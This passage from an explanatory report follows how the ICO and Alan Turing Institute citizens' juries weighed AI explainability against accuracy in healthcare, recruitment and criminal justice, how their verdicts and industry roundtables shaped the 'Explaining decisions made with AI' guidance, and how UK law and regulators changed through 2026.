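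The result of a conjoint survey in dermatology looks like the reverse of the juries'. According to the review *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, explainability carried 26.6% of the weight in patients' choices and diagnostic accuracy 20.6%. Among patients who had used AI before, the gap was wider, at 29.5% to 16.0%. And 41.6% said they would not rely on a system if neither they nor their clinician could trace its decisions. However, both results could be right. A feature's weight in such a survey depends on how much it varies between the options, so accuracy will seem less important if all the systems are fairly accurate. The juries considered systems whose accuracy differed by 20 percentage points, which is a large gap. A skin examination is also usually less urgent than a stroke.

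The closest match to the medical votes comes from *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022), which reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and the UK. Representative samples in both countries rated the importance of understanding an accurate AI system at about 3.7 out of 5 on average. Participants gave higher ratings when the stakes were high or the system was rationing something scarce. Other participants chose a point on a slider between a completely accurate system that nobody could explain and a completely explainable one that was never accurate. On average they leaned towards accuracy, especially when stakes were high or resources scarce.

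So people were most willing to give up an explanation in the cases where they valued it most. Kidney transplants combine high stakes with scarcity, and the jurors did the same there. But stakes and scarcity had an extremely small effect on the trade-off between explanation and accuracy in the largest study, in which 1,344 Americans each saw only one combination of the two. Nussberger and colleagues also concede that their definition of accuracy stressed mistakes, which may have made accuracy more attractive.

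Their results do not explain the criminal justice vote, where the stakes were high and most jurors refused to give up explanations altogether. The slider studies covered vaccines, hurricane rescue, insurance claims, hiring and standby seats on flights, but not policing or the courts. In the first of the seven studies, parole decisions received the highest median score for the importance of an explanation, but nobody in that study had to say how much accuracy they would give up to get one.

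National surveys suggest that few people put accuracy first when asked a general question. *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), from the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute, reports a survey of 4,010 adults in Britain in late 2022. Of these, 10% thought the most accurate decision was more important than an explanation, 26% wanted an explanation in some circumstances, 22% always wanted one, and 31% said that humans should make the decisions and explain them. The second wave, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), covered 3,513 people across the UK in late 2024. In that wave, 8% put accuracy first and 62% wanted an explanation every time, including 37% who wanted humans to decide.

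No juror wanted explanations every time. The jurors probably differed from survey respondents partly because they were asked a different question. The respondents had no particular decision in mind and no error rates to compare, and unlike the jurors, they could choose a human decision-maker. The week of evidence may also have contributed. *Science and Technology*, from Stanford University's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law, describes a controlled experiment by Arnesen, Fishkin and colleagues in which people who learned about specific uses of AI in decision-making became more supportive of it. The experiment concerned support for AI rather than giving up explanations, but it makes it plausible that five days of learning moved the ICO's jurors in System C's favour.

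In the medical scenarios, 31 and 33 of the 36 jurors chose the system with no explanation. The 2023 survey report cites the two juries as evidence that people put explainability before accuracy, which is wrong for these scenarios.

Other juries have considered broader questions and have tended to want human control and outside checks. The Royal Society for the encouragement of Arts, Manufactures and Commerce (RSA), whose survey question the organisers had used to recruit jurors, held its own juries on AI in three similar fields. The RSA's *Public services need citizen engagement on AI* reports that participants wanted human oversight of police stop-and-search decisions. They also feared that hiring would become harder to explain, and asked for an external body to audit employers. In healthcare, they worried most that AI would lack empathy. The ICO's jurors had dealt with that concern by leaving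 the conversation to the doctor.

In 2023 a jury of 30 Australians spent 18 days, mostly online, considering when health services should use AI to detect or diagnose disease. *AI.Care 2023*, from the trade publication Pulse+IT, reported that the jurors wanted regulators to approve a system only if it performed at least as well as current care. System A would have failed that test, however good its explanations, because it was less accurate than a human expert. The jurors also wanted openness about a system's purpose, training data, flaws and limitations. A hospital could disclose all of that about System C and still be unable to tell any patient why the system had reached its decision about them.

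## From the verdicts to the ICO and Turing guidance, 2019 to 2026

The ICO presented the verdicts to industry within weeks. In March 2019, the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute (the Turing) held three roundtables in London. One was for data scientists and researchers, one for chief data officers and other executives, and one for data protection officers, lawyers and consultants. Of the 57 people who came, 43 worked in the private sector, nine in the public sector and five in the third sector, which includes charities. Few of the organisations were small or medium-sized firms, although these make up over 99% of the UK's private sector. The ICO accepted that the discussions may therefore have overstated some concerns.

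### What industry made of the verdicts

Participants generally thought the jurors' wishes were modest and achievable, especially in healthcare, where most jurors had been willing to do without explanations. Some executives thought that organisations used technical difficulty as an excuse, and that the real obstacle was money and staff time. If they were right, few organisations face the choice that was put to the jurors.

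Participants disagreed about the jurors' view that AI explanations should resemble human ones. Some agreed with the jurors and complained that people expected more detail from AI than from a person. Others wanted a higher standard for AI because people often give self-serving explanations that do not reflect how they really decided. The data scientists added that an explanation has to justify the decision truthfully, which a bare list of causes does not do.

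The roundtables also raised matters that the juries had barely touched. A doctor may need an explanation more than the patient does. Too much detail could make people more distrustful, give away commercial secrets, reveal other people's personal data or help someone cheat the system. Companies often did not know which of their staff were responsible for explaining a decision, especially if they had bought the system from a supplier. Participants asked the ICO to separate legal requirements from good practice, and not to be too prescriptive.

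Jurors and policymakers met at a workshop in May, but the ICO did not mention the workshop in its interim report, so any effect it had on the guidance is hard to trace.

### From seven features of context to five factors

The interim report came out in June. Hubbard (2019) introduced it for the ICO in *When it comes to explaining AI decisions, context matters*, which asks whether people should get the same information about a criminal justice decision as about a healthcare one. The ICO concluded that no single approach would suit every decision. It used the juries and roundtables to identify seven features of a decision that might affect how much an explanation matters and what it is for. It also proposed a list of explanation types so that organisations would not have to start from scratch each time.

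The ICO had hoped to consult on a draft over the summer and publish in the autumn. The draft, the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2019), appeared in December, and the consultation ran until 24 January 2020. It already had the six explanation types that are in the guidance now, and the seven features had become five "contextual factors":

| Feature in the interim report | Where it went in the guidance |
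|---|---|
| How urgent the decision is | Urgency |
| How serious the consequences are | Impact |
| Who receives the explanation | Audience |
| What type of data the system uses | Data |
| Whether the person can change the facts behind the decision | Data |
| How much scope there is for bias | Domain and data |
| How open the system's inferences are to interpretation | Impact |

Domain, meaning the sector or setting, is the only new heading, although the juries compared domains throughout. *What are the contextual factors?*, part of the ICO's current guidance, describes domain as "perhaps the most crucial" factor in choosing an explanation. The ICO's example is that people may want to know different things about a criminal justice decision than about a healthcare decision.

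The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute published the final version, *Explaining decisions made with AI*, on 20 May 2020. Its three parts cover the basics, how to explain a decision in practice, and how an organisation should assign responsibility for explaining it.

The current text differs from the draft in two ways that affect how it reflects the jurors' views. In the draft, organisations considered the contextual factors only at the sixth of seven steps, when they were ready to deliver an explanation. Now they should consider them at every stage, including when they choose a system. The ICO also wrote in the draft that when a decision is based on biological or physical data, people "often prefer" simply to know what the result means for them and that the system is safe, which was close to what the jurors had said about hospitals. The wording is now "may prefer".

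### The factors and explanations in a hospital and a job application

Stroke diagnosis, one of the jury scenarios, is a safety-critical domain in which a mistake could kill someone. The data are mostly physical, the patient cannot change them, and doctors have to act quickly. In such cases the ICO suggests prioritising information about the system's safety and what the decision means for the patient. The explanation is for both the patient and the doctor, who needs enough detail to judge whether the system is right.

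In recruitment, the main worry is bias. A rejection matters but does not threaten anyone's life, and applicants have time to think about it. The data describe people's behaviour and social background, some of which they can change. The ICO therefore suggests telling applicants why the system rejected them, what data it used and how the employer guarded against discrimination. Applicants' knowledge of AI varies widely, so the employer should use plain language.

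The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* describes the six types. The last two columns below illustrate how they might apply to the jury scenarios.

| Type | What it covers | What a stroke patient might learn | What a rejected applicant might learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale | The reasons for the decision | Which signs on the scan pointed to a stroke | Which parts of the application counted against them |
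| Responsibility | Who built and manages the system, and who can review a decision | Which department can review the diagnosis | Whom to ask for a human review |
| Data | What data went into the decision and into training the system | Which scans and records the system used | Which facts about them it used, and whose careers it learned from |
| Fairness | Steps to avoid bias, and whether the person received equal treatment | Whether the system works equally well for patients of their age and ethnicity | Whether a similar applicant of another gender would have got an interview |
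| Safety and performance | Accuracy, reliability, security and robustness | How often the system is right, and how the hospital checks it | How well its past predictions turned out |
| Impact | Effects on the person and on society | What the diagnosis means for their treatment | What the rejection means for future applications |

Each type has a "process-based" side, which shows that the organisation designed and ran the system responsibly, and an "outcome-based" side, which explains the particular decision. For example, the hospital's testing records are process-based, while the reason for this patient's diagnosis is outcome-based.

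An organisation need not give everyone all six types of explanation. The ICO's *Select priority explanations by considering the domain, use case and impact* recommends putting rationale and responsibility first in most cases, then adding whatever the context calls for. In Part 2 of the 2019 draft, the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute worked through two examples close to the jury scenarios. For a system that filters job applications, they added a fairness explanation and suggested that applicants might also want impact and data explanations. For a system that helps a radiologist find cancer, they added a safety and performance explanation. Rationale remained a priority in both examples.

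### Where the ICO departed from the jurors

Most jurors would have let the NHS use a system that gave no explanation to diagnose strokes or match kidneys for transplant. The ICO reasoned that people who chose this were not necessarily willing to go without any explanation. They might prefer to leave the burden of understanding a complex decision to someone else, or they might want a different kind of explanation, such as evidence that the system is safe.

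The votes are compatible with the ICO's reading. The jurors knew System C's accuracy rate, which is part of what the guidance calls a safety and performance explanation, so they already had some evidence of performance when they gave up a rationale explanation. Nobody asked them whether they would trust an opaque system whose accuracy they did not know, so the reading is plausible but untested.

However, safety evidence alone would not satisfy the ICO. The guidance does not exempt any sector, so the default of giving a rationale applies in hospitals too. A patient may leave the details to a doctor, but the doctor then needs a rationale to review.

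The ICO's advice on choosing a model, in *Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information*, has the same effect. An organisation should use a "black box" only if it has thoroughly considered the risks and has the staff and resources to run it responsibly. It also needs supplementary tools that can give people "meaningful information about the rationale of any given outcome". System C, as the organisers described it, would fail that test. A real deep neural network might pass. The ICO accepts that opaque models are likely to be the most effective for tasks such as classifying images.

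The type of data also matters. For high-impact systems that use biological or physical data, organisations should give great weight to safety and performance, which leaves room for a complex model in stroke diagnosis. If the data concern people's behaviour or social characteristics, they should choose a model that people can interpret rather than a black box. The ICO counts random forests, such as System B, as black boxes, so its advice weighs against the system that most jurors chose for recruitment, as well as the one they chose for hospitals.

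In recruitment, the ICO was partly answering a different question from the jurors, although it may appear to have overruled them twice in favour of more explanation. It lists 11 broadly interpretable techniques, including several that learn from data, and advises organisations that careful preparation can make such models more accurate. A juror who chose System B because System A made too many mistakes might have been happy with one of these models.

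Van der Veer and colleagues drew a different conclusion from the healthcare votes. They argued against a right to explanation that applies in every context, because it could force the NHS to give up accuracy that most jurors wanted to keep.

The two positions are closer than they look, because the ICO allows a hospital to use an opaque model and add an explanation afterwards. If that explanation is faithful to the model, patients can have a right to explanation with little loss of accuracy. If Rudin is right that such explanations can mislead, the hospital must still choose between accuracy and giving patients the model's real reasons. The ICO advises organisations to use the most reliable tools available and tell people that these do not give the full picture, which is honest but does not remove Rudin's objection.

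The ICO was not free to adopt the jurors' verdict anyway. In the draft, the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute argued that the binding articles of the GDPR implied a right to an explanation of solely automated decisions, even though only a recital mentioned it. They added that, under the general principles of fairness, transparency and accountability, organisations should also explain decisions in which AI only helped a person to decide. On that reading, the 36 jurors' vote could not have released the NHS from its duty to explain. The guidance is good practice, not a statutory code, so ignoring one of its recommendations does not in itself break the law.

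### How much the juries influenced the guidance

The best evidence of the juries' influence is the ICO's own account of where the five factors came from. The ICO credits its primary research, "particularly with members of the public". That passage does not name the juries, but they were the only research with the public that the ICO described in the interim report. The account slightly overstates the public's role in the audience factor, since the roundtables, not the juries, had stressed how much depends on who receives an explanation.

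The jurors' reasons for wanting explanations also appear in the guidance. They had wanted people to be able to challenge a rejection, change their behaviour or check for bias. The guidance lists the first two as the purposes of a rationale explanation, and showing people that they have not suffered discrimination as a purpose of a fairness explanation. The ICO might well have written the same list without the juries, because roundtable participants had recognised the same uses and the GDPR already gave people the right to contest some automated decisions.

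The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute adopted one of the jurors' general conclusions almost unchanged in the draft. They wrote that people who would expect an explanation from a human should expect one from whoever is accountable for the AI system. When it launched the draft, the ICO cited the juries for the related finding that AI explanations should be similar to human ones. Most jurors had also thought that an explanation mattered less where a human would not give one, but the ICO did not turn this into an exemption.

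The roundtables' influence on the draft is at least as easy to see. Its section on risks repeats their four worries about excessive detail in the same order and answers each one. Under the draft, for instance, organisations do not have to reveal their source code, and fear of cheating is a strong reason to withhold details mainly when a system is used to detect wrongdoing. Participants had suggested a hierarchy of explanations from which people could choose the detail they needed, and the draft recommended presenting the most relevant explanations first and the rest in a second layer. Part 3 addresses the confusion about responsibility inside companies.

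Much of the rest of the guidance cannot have come from the juries, because the organisers had not asked jurors what an explanation should contain, how to present it or when to give it. The ICO said the findings did not translate directly into advice on these points. The Turing contributed its academics' expertise in ethics, public policy, data science and AI, and the legal duties came from the GDPR.

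The juries' reasons therefore had more visible influence than their votes. The reasons helped persuade the ICO that context matters and were the source of some of the features that make up context. The hospital votes, the juries' most striking result, did not become a recommendation.

### The guidance since 2020

Hackston's *Reflecting on the first year of the ‘Explaining decisions made with AI’* (July 2021) looked back on the ICO's work with organisations that use AI to make or support decisions about people. Hackston argued that AI would bring economic benefits only if people trusted organisations to use their information fairly. A copy of the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Explaining decisions made with artificial intelligence* dated October 2022 still had the same three parts and five annexes.

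The law has changed more than the guidance. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, which covered solely automated decisions, with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox reports in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. The ICO, quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*, describes the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". The Act also rewrote the separate rules for police and other law enforcement bodies, which appear in the Data Protection Act 2018 under the heading *Automated individual decision-making*.

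The change affects the jury scenarios unevenly. Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* notes that stricter rules still apply to "special category" data, including health data. An employer can now automate shortlisting more freely, provided it has safeguards and avoids such data, but a hospital faces tighter limits on fully automated diagnosis. The jurors were more relaxed about hospitals than about employers, but they were voting on explanations, while the Act mainly concerns when an organisation may automate a decision.

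A right to challenge decisions also makes explanations more important in one respect, since it is hard to argue with a decision without knowing the reasons for it. In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice settled part of the old argument about the GDPR when it confirmed, in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that people are entitled to a genuine explanation of the logic and results of an automated decision. The UK, which had left the EU, was loosening its own rules at about the same time.

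On 31 March 2026 the ICO published draft guidance on the new articles for consultation, which closed on 29 May (ICO, 2026). The draft updates the ICO's older guidance on automated decisions and does not replace the guidance written with the Turing. According to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, the draft covers significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. The Turing guidance also covers the more common case of a recruiter or doctor who uses AI as an aid.

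A statutory code will carry more weight than either. Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) reported in August that the ICO was preparing a code on AI and automated decision-making. On 30 September 2026 a new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions, as the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (2026) announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*. The Commission still uses the initials ICO.

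In October the new body asked for evidence on agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks such as booking or buying on someone's behalf. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, reports that the evidence will help shape the code, and that the body named the guidance on explaining decisions as one of four existing pieces of guidance it is building on. The jurors' views could therefore indirectly influence the code.

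The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising dated 13 November, describes both the guidance on automated decisions and the code as still forthcoming. The Turing guidance remains on the ICO's website with its five factors, six explanation types and credit to members of the public. The ICO has added a notice at the top that the 2025 Act is in force, so organisations have to work out for themselves how advice written around the old Article 22 fits the new law.
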